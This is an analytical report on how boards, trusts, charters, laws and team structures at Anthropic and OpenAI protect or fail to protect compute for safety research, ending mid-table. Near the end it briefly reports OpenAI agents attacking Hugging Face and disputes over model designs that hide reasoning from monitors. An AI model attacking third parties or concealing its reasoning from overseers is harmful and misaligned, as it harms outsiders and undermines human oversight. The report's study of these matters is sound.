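Anthropic says the fund might, for example, make large donations to non-profits or direct payments to particular groups of people. It also wants bolder responses to AI's effects on jobs, beyond the $200 million it has already committed to studying and addressing them. It rules out using the shares for lobbying or political giving. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the company promised more details about the fund's governance and structure in the coming months.

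Unlike OpenAI's grant, the fund leaves the money under the company's control. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so its independence will depend on rules that Anthropic writes and on the founders and trust that hold power over Anthropic. According to thezvi, the fund's shares carry no votes until it sells them, when they become ordinary voting shares. Its stake of nearly 5 per cent in Anthropic therefore gives it no say in how the company uses its chips.

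It is unclear whether the fund could pay for safety research inside Anthropic. A wholly owned subsidiary could presumably buy research or compute from its parent if its rules allowed it. But Anthropic says it keeps work such as safety and interpretability research (the study of how models work internally) in the company because the work has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". It presents the fund as a way to pursue its mission by other means, which suggests it doesn't intend the fund to pay for its own safety teams.

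That reasoning leaves speculative safety research without a clear source of funding. It hardly has "for-profit value", since no product payoff is expected, but Anthropic's examples for the fund don't include it either. Anthropic's managers may well support such work anyway, but it would have to compete with everything else in the ordinary research budget.

The fund would have enough money to pay for the safety research. If it sold 4 per cent of its shares a year at the assumed listing price, it would raise about $2.5 billion. Safety research using 6 per cent of Anthropic's research compute would cost less than a third of that, about $710 million a year at the rate of the first half of 2026.

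Money alone would not secure chips in a company that is short of them, so the fund would have to order computing capacity a year or more ahead and keep it separate from Anthropic's shared pool. Someone other than the managers of that pool would also have to decide which experiments used the reserved capacity.

Other Anthropic shares may eventually support safety research elsewhere. According to The Straits Times, roughly 20 per cent of the company is intended for public purposes through the fund, the founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and a scheme that matches employees' donations. The founders' pledges are not binding, and donors can choose causes unrelated to AI. Even if much of the money went to safety charities, it would pay for research outside the company, and Anthropic's own teams would still have to bargain for their chips.

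## Commitments by boards, trusts and company charters

Anthropic's safety teams negotiate for compute with managers who report to the chief executive. Only the board of directors ranks above him, and it can attach conditions to the company's budget or replace him. Whether a board would stop managers from cutting speculative research depends largely on who chooses its directors. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given much of that choice to bodies with a public purpose.

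### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after an offering that raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), so the governance terms in its October filing now apply. These terms give most of the control over the company to the holders of two special shares, which carry no right to profits.

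Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the only Class T share, which elects four of the company's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The seven co-founders hold the only Class F share through a company they own together. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each but together can never carry more than 49.9 per cent of the vote on those matters.

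Each founder who remains in the founders' company has one vote on how to use the Class F share (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*), so four people can control it. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Reports differ on when the arrangement ends. Lichtenberg writes that the share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while a columnist in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* says the arrangement ends about three years after the number falls below three.

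The trust has five seats, four of them filled by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic says they hold no equity and are independent of its management and investors. They have no personal reason to prefer revenue to research, but they lack a background in the research. thezvi thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

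*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. They can advise, and they can elect and remove directors. If executives halved the safety team's chips, the trustees would first have to find out, which is hard when the company publishes no regular figure for safety. They would then have to persuade their four directors to restore the chips, or replace those directors with people who would. By then the quarter could be over and the experiments cancelled.

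Even a majority of seats may not give the trust's directors a majority of votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that one of the trust's four seats was vacant on 7 October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the charter let the chief executive break a tie. The trust could therefore lose a vote on the chief executive's own budget because it had been slow to fill a seat. The post describes the charter before the listing, so the rule on ties may since have changed.

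The board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both. The board could give this committee a veto over cuts to speculative research without amending the charter, though a later board could withdraw the veto just as easily.

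### How the trust can be overruled

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes three ways the trust's terms could be changed at the time. The trustees could agree a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. As a failsafe for investors, a supermajority of stockholders could also change the terms without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to grow over time, because Anthropic expected the need for commitment to increase as its technology became more powerful.

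loops found no such override in the charter in force in early October 2026. Under that charter, Anthropic could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only if the trust consented and a supermajority of several share classes agreed. loops presumes that a large majority of shareholders can still dissolve the trust under the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

After reading Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which pay nothing and, according to the statement, carry votes "only on certain limited matters". An employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares that person has pledged to charity, according to thezvi. His summary of the rule for overruling the trust gives no voting threshold, but it implies that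 the founders need the employees' support.

The listing has probably made the trust safer from investors. If the stockholders' failsafe survives and counts votes in the usual way, outside investors can't use it unless the founders join them, because the Class F share carries more votes than all of theirs. But a safety budget mainly needs protection from executives, and the founders include the chief executive, the president and Tom Brown, who runs Anthropic's compute. If the trustees tried to force them to release chips, the founders would already hold half of what it takes to overrule the trust.

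The employees would then decide the matter. People who have pledged shares to charity may care more about safety than the average investor, but their planned donations also grow with the share price, which gives them a reason to side with executives who want the chips for a new model. According to the Los Angeles Times columnist, one of the murkier parts of the structure is what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety.

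thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, and the Class E shares will expire along with the founders' share. This could help a research budget in the long run, but thezvi doubts it will happen before the most dangerous period in AI development.

### What public benefit status requires

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose in its charter, which is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. None of the three has a set priority over the others. Directors may therefore fund research that earns nothing, but they don't have to. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose.

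The purpose is also too broad to imply a budget. Willison (2026) compared Anthropic's charter documents and found that the 2021 version referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", which later versions replaced with humanity's long-term benefit. A company could claim to serve either aim whether it gave speculative safety research 10 per cent of its compute or none.

Stockholders can sue directors who fail to balance these interests, and the listing has made that much easier. In a private benefit corporation, Delaware's corporation law requires them to hold at least 2 per cent of the shares between them, which would be about $22 billion of stock at Anthropic's offer price. In a listed company, $2 million is enough. Winning would still be difficult, because informed and disinterested directors meet the duty as long as a person of sound judgment could approve their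 decision. A board that moved chips from safety experiments to customers could argue that the revenue would pay for more research later. People outside the company whom its models might harm can't sue under this rule.

### OpenAI's foundation and the White House accord

OpenAI's arrangement resembles Anthropic's, with a non-profit in place of the trust. Since the company restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has appointed the company's directors and can remove them. At first, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves. The old non-profit board had similar power and used it to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

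The foundation's safety committee, which Kolter chairs, can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, under conditions that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published when she let the restructuring proceed. Executives who want to launch a product therefore have to satisfy the committee, and will provide the computing power for the tests it asks for. The committee has less leverage over research on models that don't yet exist, because there is no launch to delay. It could perhaps refuse a release until OpenAI funded such research, but that would stretch its power over products into control of a budget.

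On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. A board committee has only the powers the board delegates to it, so it could protect a research budget only if the directors separately decided that it should.

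| Body | Who chooses its members | Main power | Who can overrule it | Control of a research budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | The trustees | Elects and removes four of seven directors | Founders and employees together | Only through directors |
| Anthropic's founders' company | The co-founders are its members | 50.1% of general votes | Class A holders decide if the founders are split | Through three directors, and as executives |
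| Anthropic's board | The trust and the founders | Supervises executives | The trust can replace four directors | Yes, if it chooses to use it |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its own board | Appoints and removes the company's directors | State attorneys general, if it breaches its legal duties | Only through directors |
| OpenAI's safety committee | The foundation's board | Can halt a release | The foundation's board, within the 2025 conditions | None directly |
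| Committee under the White House accord | Each company's board | Whatever the board delegates | The same board | Only if delegated |

### The pause pledge that Anthropic rewrote

None of these boards is publicly known to have guaranteed a safety budget, so the best evidence on whether such a guarantee would last comes from other promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a formal, published commitment, once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version relies more on safety roadmaps and risk reports.

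Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer would propose changes, and the board would approve them after consulting the trust. If Anthropic followed this procedure in 2026, the executives whom the pledge constrained proposed removing it, and the trustees could advise against the removal but not prevent it.

The exception for a company without a lead reflects Anthropic's continuing argument that if one developer stops and its rivals continue, the world gets the same dangerous models a little later, from companies that may be less careful. thezvi reads the October filing as ruling out pacing by Anthropic alone, apart from its promise to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic's argument has some merit, but the exception makes the pledge weakest when no company has a significant lead and all are under pressure to cut corners.

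Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* covers a report by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that has long warned of catastrophic AI risk. The report's seven outside reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Several of the reviewers are prominent advocates who share the institute's concerns, though the panel still gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+. The four companies have very different boards and owners, which suggests that competition did more to weaken the pledges than any one company's governance.

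Anthropic could change the terms of its pause pledge instead of breaking it. Because the policy was published, people could see the change by comparing versions. OpenAI left its compute pledge in place while the Superalignment team got less compute than promised, which was harder for outsiders to detect. But publishing the policy did not keep Anthropic's pause pledge in place, and the trust had a right to be consulted about the change but could not block it.

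On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei made a new promise that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He also said the company would not bend to business or political pressure and would keep investing in safety research. This sounds stronger than the February policy because it has no exception for competitors. However, he named no threshold, amount or date, and the company itself will judge when it is confident. American courts usually treat statements this general as too vague for an investor to rely on.

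### Why a pause is harder to promise than a budget

The loss of the pause pledge doesn't prove that a promise about research spending would also be dropped. A pause stops the company's most valuable work for an unknown time. Under Gan's square-root rule, a company that uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research would slow its progress by only about 4 per cent if it moved 4 percentage points to safety. An executive could accept that slowdown without fearing that a rival would take the lead, so Anthropic's main argument against pausing unilaterally is much weaker against a research budget.

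A research budget is easier to erode quietly than a pledge to pause training, though. If a company keeps training after crossing a published danger threshold, its safety staff and any embedded evaluators are likely to notice. A safety team whose share of compute falls from 5 per cent to 4 per cent between quarters may not be sure it has been cut, especially if the company has bought more chips in the meantime. The company also has to honour the budget every quarter, whereas it may never reach the threshold that triggers a pause.

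A company can keep a promise to pause training without keeping a promise to fund safety research, and vice versa. It could pause training and use all the idle chips to serve customers, without paying for any safety experiments, or it could fund a large safety team for years and never pause. The February revision is therefore good evidence about who can release Anthropic from a written promise, but weaker evidence about how tempted it would be to abandon a promise to reserve a modest share of resources for safety research.

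### Terms that need outside consent

A company could bind itself more firmly by writing a minimum into its charter, for example that safety research will receive at least 4 per cent of all compute in every half-year. The clause would require the trust's consent before the company went below that minimum or amended the clause. If amendments didn't need the trust's consent, the directors could propose deleting the minimum and the founders could win the shareholder vote. Companies do change their governance terms. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' voting control before its IPO.

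Anthropic's own charter contains precedents for such a clause. The company needed the trust's consent to convert the Class T share. Earlier versions, which loops also describes, required either 61 per cent of directors (five votes on a board of seven) or the director elected by preferred investors to approve certain decisions listed in a confidential agreement. This gave investors special protection for matters they cared about, and a company could protect a research budget the same way.

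Executives who missed the minimum might not ask for consent, so the trustees would need reliable figures to use their veto. An independent auditor would have to report to the trust directly. The charter would also have to refer to a definition of safety research that somebody could update, and whoever controlled the definition could weaken the minimum without amending the charter. Even a well-drafted clause would be only as secure as the trust, which the founders and employees can overrule.

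A contract with investors gives outsiders the right to sue, but they can waive it. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares privately alongside the public offering, according to The Tech Portal. These companies make chips or sell computing, so they would have little reason to object if Anthropic spent less on safety and more on building larger models. A charity or government that funded the company in return for protected research would be a better counterparty. Its contract could require the company to pay an outside research fund for every chip-hour it failed to deliver.

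Rival AI companies could also sign contracts with each other, which would reduce the fear of falling behind, but American antitrust law limits what they can agree to. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat a joint promise to slow development as an illegal restriction of output, even if its purpose is safety. A promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own development schedule "looks very different to a court", though existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. A contract for fixed contributions of chips or money to shared research would probably be safer than one limiting the share of resources each company devotes to capabilities. However, it would support the shared research without protecting each company's internal safety budget.

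### False reports and broken promises

The liability for misreporting that Dean and Larsen want would discourage false compute figures, but it would not require a company to spend anything on safety research. A company could cut safety research from 6 per cent of its research compute to 1 per cent without incurring that liability, as long as it reported the figures accurately.

| What the company does | Under a duty to report accurately | Under a duty to give 6 per cent |
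|---|---|---|
| Gives 6 per cent and reports 6 | Complies | Complies |
| Gives 1 per cent and reports 1 | Complies | In breach |
| Gives 1 per cent and reports 6 | In breach | In breach |
| Gives 6 per cent and reports nothing | In breach | Complies |

A company can cut the share it reserves for speculative safety research and still comply with the disclosure rule, as long as it reports the cut honestly. The rule may still help, because once staff and legislators know about a cut, staff can threaten to leave and legislators can ask questions. Shareholders have less leverage at Anthropic, where Class A holders can sell but can't outvote the founders. Nobody could force an executive to keep the share at 6 per cent, though one might do so just to avoid bad publicity.

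The law treats promises in securities filings a little differently from reports of past spending. If Anthropic told investors that it had a rule reserving 6 per cent of its research compute for safety when no such rule existed, that would be a false statement. But investors would usually have no claim if the company sincerely said it planned to spend 6 per cent and later changed its mind. Even a false figure might bring no penalty, since investors generally have to show that it mattered to them and caused a loss. In the first half of 2026, 6 per cent of Anthropic's research compute would have cost about $356 million, or 2 per cent of revenue, and a judge might decide that shareholders wouldn't care whether the company had spent it.

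California's SB 53, which Dean and Larsen would use as a starting point, goes further than their disclosure proposal requires. It makes large developers publish a safety framework and penalises them for breaking it or making certain false statements. A company that wrote a compute minimum into its framework would therefore have a legal duty to meet it. The company could still publicly drop the minimum, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge, by amending the framework and publishing the new version with a justification within 30 days.

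The penalty is also small, at no more than $1 million per violation, less than the $1.44 million cost of running 1,000 chips for 30 days. Suppose Anthropic had promised 6 per cent of its research compute in the first half of 2026 but delivered only $72 million worth. It would have freed chips costing $284 million, which could have brought in about $1.9 billion at the average revenue it earned per dollar spent on serving customers. Even if the extra customers had been worth half the average, the gain would have far exceeded the fine.

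A law that set the minimum directly, as the AI Futures Project proposes, would create a duty that no company could amend. It would also bind competitors, so executives could no longer argue that keeping the promise meant falling behind them. The drawback is that legislators would have to define safety research, and would be slow to correct a definition that companies had learned to exploit. A regulator could keep the technical definitions up to date while the law fixed the minimum and the penalty. If the penalty required a company to deliver the missing chip-hours in the next half-year, plus an extra amount, its value would rise with demand for chips.

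## Whether a separate unit is easier to cut

A law that fixed a minimum share of compute for safety research would still let each company decide where its safety researchers work. A company can give them a separate unit with its own head and budget, or spread them across the teams that build and release models. OpenAI has tried both since 2023, and most of the evidence comes from there.

### How each arrangement could fail

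One argument against a separate unit is that it is easier to close. A chief executive can end a unit of 40 people with a single announcement, whereas cutting the same 40 from ten different teams would require ten managers to act. A unit also depends on a senior sponsor to argue for its budget in meetings that its researchers don't attend. If the sponsor leaves, the unit can lose its compute even though nobody has changed their mind about the research. Few people inside the company will fight the closure, because no product release depends on speculative research.

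The case for a separate unit is that cuts to it are easier to notice. An accountant can add up its staff and chips, its head knows what the company promised and has the standing to complain, and journalists can report its closure. Cuts to research spread across teams are harder to see. If 40 researchers work on speculative safety across a company, and ten managers each move one of them from long-term experiments to testing the next release, the company has cut that research by a quarter, perhaps without any executive knowing.

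A separate unit and an embedded group could lose the same amount of research on average. Suppose a separate unit of 40 researchers has a 20 per cent chance of closure each year, while an embedded group of 40 loses 20 per cent of its remaining members to other work each year. After four years, the expected number of researchers is about 16 in both cases. But the separate unit has either 40 people or none, and everybody knows which, whereas outsiders may still believe the embedded group has 40 when it has about 16. This difference in visibility matters only if somebody who learns of the loss can act on it, such as a board, a legislator or a recruit choosing between employers.

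### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team of about 25 people in May 2024, within days of Sutskever and Leike announcing that they were leaving. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", as Goldman and Kahn report. OpenAI said it had moved the remaining researchers into its wider research organisation rather than keep them isolated, according to The Information.

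Some people who work on AI safety thought this could help. Several experts told The Information that separating the team might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Researchers who build models may see a separate safety team as rivals for chips, or as critics who don't have to release products themselves. If the two groups work together, the safety researchers learn sooner how the next model works, and their colleagues have a reason to want their experiments to succeed.

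The same article gave critics reason for doubt because the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman. OpenAI also created a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board, but its members were half of the eight-member board, including Altman.

The argument for integration is about where researchers work. A company could put safety researchers beside the people who train its models and still give them control of compute reserved for safety experiments. OpenAI did not say how much compute the Superalignment researchers would keep when they joined their new teams.

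*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that, by the count of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, about 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and only about 16 were left by August 2024. OpenAI uses "AGI" to mean autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Those who had left included John Schulman, the co-founder who had taken over the alignment work from Leike.

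Kokotajlo's count includes people outside the Superalignment team, and the departures he described ran through 2024, so some came before the closure. He had left in April and was a critic of the company. OpenAI defended its safety record in its reply to Goldman but did not give another number. Kokotajlo said the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up", which makes it hard to tell how many would have stayed if OpenAI had kept the team.

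The case fits the claim that a separate unit depends on its sponsors, since the team ended as soon as both sponsors had left. But even while it was separate, the team got far less compute than it was promised, so closing it cut much less research than closing a fully funded team would have.

The closure also shows that a separate unit's visibility can attract outside scrutiny. Leike could point to a team and a published promise, and within ten weeks of the closure five senators had written to OpenAI asking about its compute. OpenAI's reply gave no figure for the compute used, and there is no public evidence that the letter led to any more of it.

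### The teams OpenAI broke up later

In October 2024 OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned. He had advised executives and the board on how prepared the company and the world were for more capable AI. Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that the team's economists would move under the new chief economist and the rest of the staff would join other teams. OpenAI gave no reason for the dissolution, according to heise online's *Artificial General Intelligence*.

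Brundage left OpenAI because he wanted more freedom to publish and more independence from the industry, and because he had already told executives much of what he thought they needed to do. Budgets had little to do with his decision, and he still encouraged people to work at the company. His team therefore seems to have ended because he chose to leave, although OpenAI may have wanted to reorganise it anyway.

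Only part of the team's work was speculative safety research. Under Brundage, it and an earlier policy team started OpenAI's programme of outside testers and drove the creation of its first system cards, which describe a model's risks at release. Both help the company launch products. The teams also published papers on regulating advanced AI and on compute governance. These had no obvious product benefit, but they were more about policy than about controlling AI systems. Such work needs few chips, so a compute reserve would have done little to protect it. A policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage left soon afterwards, telling colleagues that she saw no place at the company to continue that kind of work.

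Some of the team's projects were due to go to Mission Alignment, a group under Joshua Achiam that Altman had announced in September 2024. OpenAI disbanded that group too in early 2026 and transferred its seven employees, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports. Any project that had moved there therefore had its team disbanded twice in about 16 months.

*OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the reassignments. Platformer says the team promoted the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, while Ropek quotes OpenAI's description of work to keep its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The second description sounds closer to technical safety research, but neither report suggests that the team's seven people were running experiments like the Superalignment team's. The case is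 more useful as evidence about sponsors, because it shows that a team can close while its leader is still at the company. Achiam stayed on as chief futurist and did not announce his departure until July 2026.

That July, OpenAI put its safety teams and much of its research under one executive. In a memo quoted by Zeff in WIRED, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving after the change. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

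Chen said that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. These are good reasons to integrate the people who test models before release, but more frequent releases are also a reason to keep speculative research separate. If each release takes four weeks of a researcher's time, going from two releases a year to six raises the total from 8 weeks to 24. A researcher who sits with the launch team will find it harder to refuse release work than one who reports elsewhere.

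The Financial Times then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had shut its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, telling Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agreed that senior staff within existing teams now held these responsibilities, but they disagreed about whether that meant the team no longer existed. Even the closure of a named unit can therefore be hard to establish.

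Preparedness mostly did work that a company needs before it can launch a model. Within a day of the report, OpenAI said which subjects had research leaders and that all those leaders reported to Jain. It never published a similar account of the Superalignment team's projects. This difference only weakly supports the claim that work product teams would miss is easier to reassign, because OpenAI was responding to an embarrassing story about Preparedness and had a strong reason to describe the new arrangement.

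OpenAI also breaks up units that have nothing to do with safety. In November 2026 it disbanded its robotics team, moving the researchers to the main research group under Chen and the applied robotics and hardware teams to the product organisation. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) attributes the change to new thinking about how to build general-purpose robots. The company had already booked a stand at a robotics conference that week, and Fortune found it empty, according to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026).

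OpenAI had a technical argument for this. In an Nvidia study cited by Infobae, an agent built on OpenAI's general model Astra succeeded at 74.8 per cent of object-handling tasks in simulation, against 51 per cent for the best specialised robotics model in the ranking. But the company was also trying to contain costs. Altman had told staff to drop side projects, and OpenAI abandoned its video generator, Sora, partly to free compute for other uses.

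OpenAI closed a robotics team in 2020 and formed a new one only in 2024, so a closed unit can come back, but slowly. If OpenAI tends to absorb any unit whose work its main research programme might cover, closing a safety unit is weaker evidence of its attitude to safety than critics assume. Such a closure still supports the view that separate units are easy to close at OpenAI.

### Groups that lasted

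Anthropic is the usual counter-example, since it says safety is "not siloed into one function". But it also has separate teams, and there is no public report that it closed its Safeguards Research Team when Mrinank Sharma resigned as the team's head. This is some evidence that a safety team can outlast its head, though Sharma was a less important sponsor than Sutskever, and the founders still run Anthropic, which they created to focus more on safety.

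Google DeepMind has also kept a safety group for years. A spokeswoman told the columnist in Mint that the company had "an extensive team contributing to it across the company", but gave no number. A group that never closes can still run short of resources. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), an analysis on the site fi-le.net, reports that safety researchers its author knows at Google DeepMind seem to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. This account is second-hand and gives no figures, but outsiders would probably learn about a gradual loss of resources in an embedded group in just this way.

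| Group | Start | Size | Sponsor | Protected resource | Event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment | July 2023 | about 25 | Sutskever and Leike | 20% compute pledge, never a budget line | Both leaders left, May 2024 | Folded into wider research |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | by 2024 | not published | Brundage | none known | Brundage left, October 2024 | Staff spread across teams |
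| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | September 2024 | 7 | Altman and Achiam | none known | Achiam given a new role, early 2026 | Staff reassigned |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | 2023 | not published | head of safety systems | none known | Safety merged with research, July 2026 | Work divided by subject; OpenAI denies disbanding it |
| Anthropic, alignment teams | 2021 | not published | the founders | none known | Head of safeguards research left, February 2026 | No closure reported |
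| Google DeepMind, safety group | by 2017 | not published | Shane Legg, a co-founder (in 2024) | none known | none reported | No closure reported |

Only the Superalignment team was publicly promised resources, and it never received most of them. Since none of the teams, separate or embedded, had a working ring-fence, these cases can't show whether a separate unit with one would survive the loss of its sponsor.

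Every closure in the table happened at OpenAI, and both lasting groups were at other companies, so differences between the companies may explain the outcomes. Anthropic's founders may have protected its alignment teams however the company was organised, and Google DeepMind's parent company makes large profits from other businesses.

### Who can object

The heads of separate units, such as Leike, did speak publicly, but mostly when they left. When Brundage left, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI, though he added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this.

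Researchers without a unit of their own can also reach senior people. In the summer of 2026 Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued against new model designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning from the people monitoring it. He raised the issue in a Slack channel that included the chief scientist, and later discussed a written proposal with a director and a senior executive, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

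OpenAI fired Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, that autumn after an investigation into leaks. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the decision was "not about raising safety concerns" (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The researchers dispute this, and Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns. Outsiders can't check either version. A separate safety unit would have had the same confidentiality rules, so the firings are poor evidence against integration.

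Leike ran a team with a published compute pledge, so he could say the team was short of compute, and others could compare its share with the pledge. The three researchers who lost their jobs objected to model designs and to limits on contact with outside assessors. Those objections may matter more, but they don't show whether the company was giving safety research fewer resources.

Merging research and safety also changes who settles disputes between them. When METR, an outside safety group, investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. OpenAI told the reporters of the Hindustan Times article that Glaese wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. She was by then responsible for both research and safety. A separate head of safety might have pressed harder for access, and the disagreement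 would then have gone to someone above the heads of both research and safety.

### What became of the research

Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its research. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the people who stayed at OpenAI had moved to teams where they could do similar work. Others took their ideas elsewhere, including Leike, who joined Anthropic within weeks to continue the same line of work, so the field kept some of what OpenAI lost.

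The team's main published results included a paper on experiments in which a weak model supervised a stronger one. Twelve people wrote it, and Goldman lists five of them among the departures: Sutskever, Leike, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. A company can assign a project to a new team, but the new team will work more slowly if the people who designed the experiments have left.

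OpenAI still does alignment research. Glaese was its head of alignment before her promotion, and the statement in Financial Express describes monitorability, the ability to follow a model's reasoning, as a long-standing core of the research programme that receives "significant resources", without giving an amount. Monitorability research may help to control future systems, but it is also useful now because OpenAI needs to watch the agents it already runs.

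An embedded group is likely to keep the research that helps with the next model and gradually lose the rest. Goldman points out that techniques from AGI safety researchers have already helped companies stop current models from writing malware or abusive text. Managers have good reason to keep paying for this work. It is harder to tell whether they also pay for experiments with no foreseeable use, because the same team may do both.

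Publication counts are a doubtful way round this problem. The fi-le.net analysis collected 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards. It used an AI model to estimate from each title whether the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The estimated safety share rose at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, but fell at Anthropic. Taken at face value, these trends suggest that OpenAI turned towards safety research even as it kept breaking up its safety teams, and that Anthropic, which praised integration, turned away from it.

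The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so relabelling one title changes a typical year's share by 17 percentage points. The change would be about 6 points at Anthropic and just over 1 at Google DeepMind. Suppose OpenAI published six posts in the year before a closure and six in the year after, and the number about safety fell from three to one. Chance alone would produce a fall at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

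*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* also assumes that each company's safety share moves continuously over time, so an abrupt drop after May 2024 would look gradual. Companies also publish research months or years after paying for it. Some of OpenAI's 2024 output came from work it funded in 2023, when the Superalignment team still existed.

Readers can rarely tell from a title whether safety work is speculative, and companies choose what to publish. Brundage left partly because of publishing constraints, and Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research about AGI risks. According to the analysis, a blog post means something different at each company, and Anthropic's falling share may only mean that its product teams are posting more. The counts therefore don't show whether OpenAI's speculative research grew, shrank or stayed the same.

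### Separating structure from lost support

The publicly reported cases probably make separation look more dangerous than it is. Suppose that five of ten separate units and five of ten embedded groups lose most of their resources. If journalists report all five cases among the separate units but only one among the embedded groups, separation will look five times as risky even though the risk is the same. The closure of a seven-person team at OpenAI made the news, while the loss of about 14 people from the company's wider AGI safety staff became public because a former colleague counted them.

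Another difficulty is that sponsors tend to leave around the time of a reorganisation. The exits of summer 2026 went well beyond safety. OpenAI's second-in-command, its chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer left or announced their departures within about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). One source in the article said the departures cleared out underperforming leaders and were long overdue. Heidecke's exit may therefore reflect a general change of management as much as a loss of support for safety research.

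Sorting the cases by what happened to the sponsor and to the unit shows where better evidence could come from.

| | Sponsor stayed at the company | Sponsor left or stopped work |
|---|---|---|
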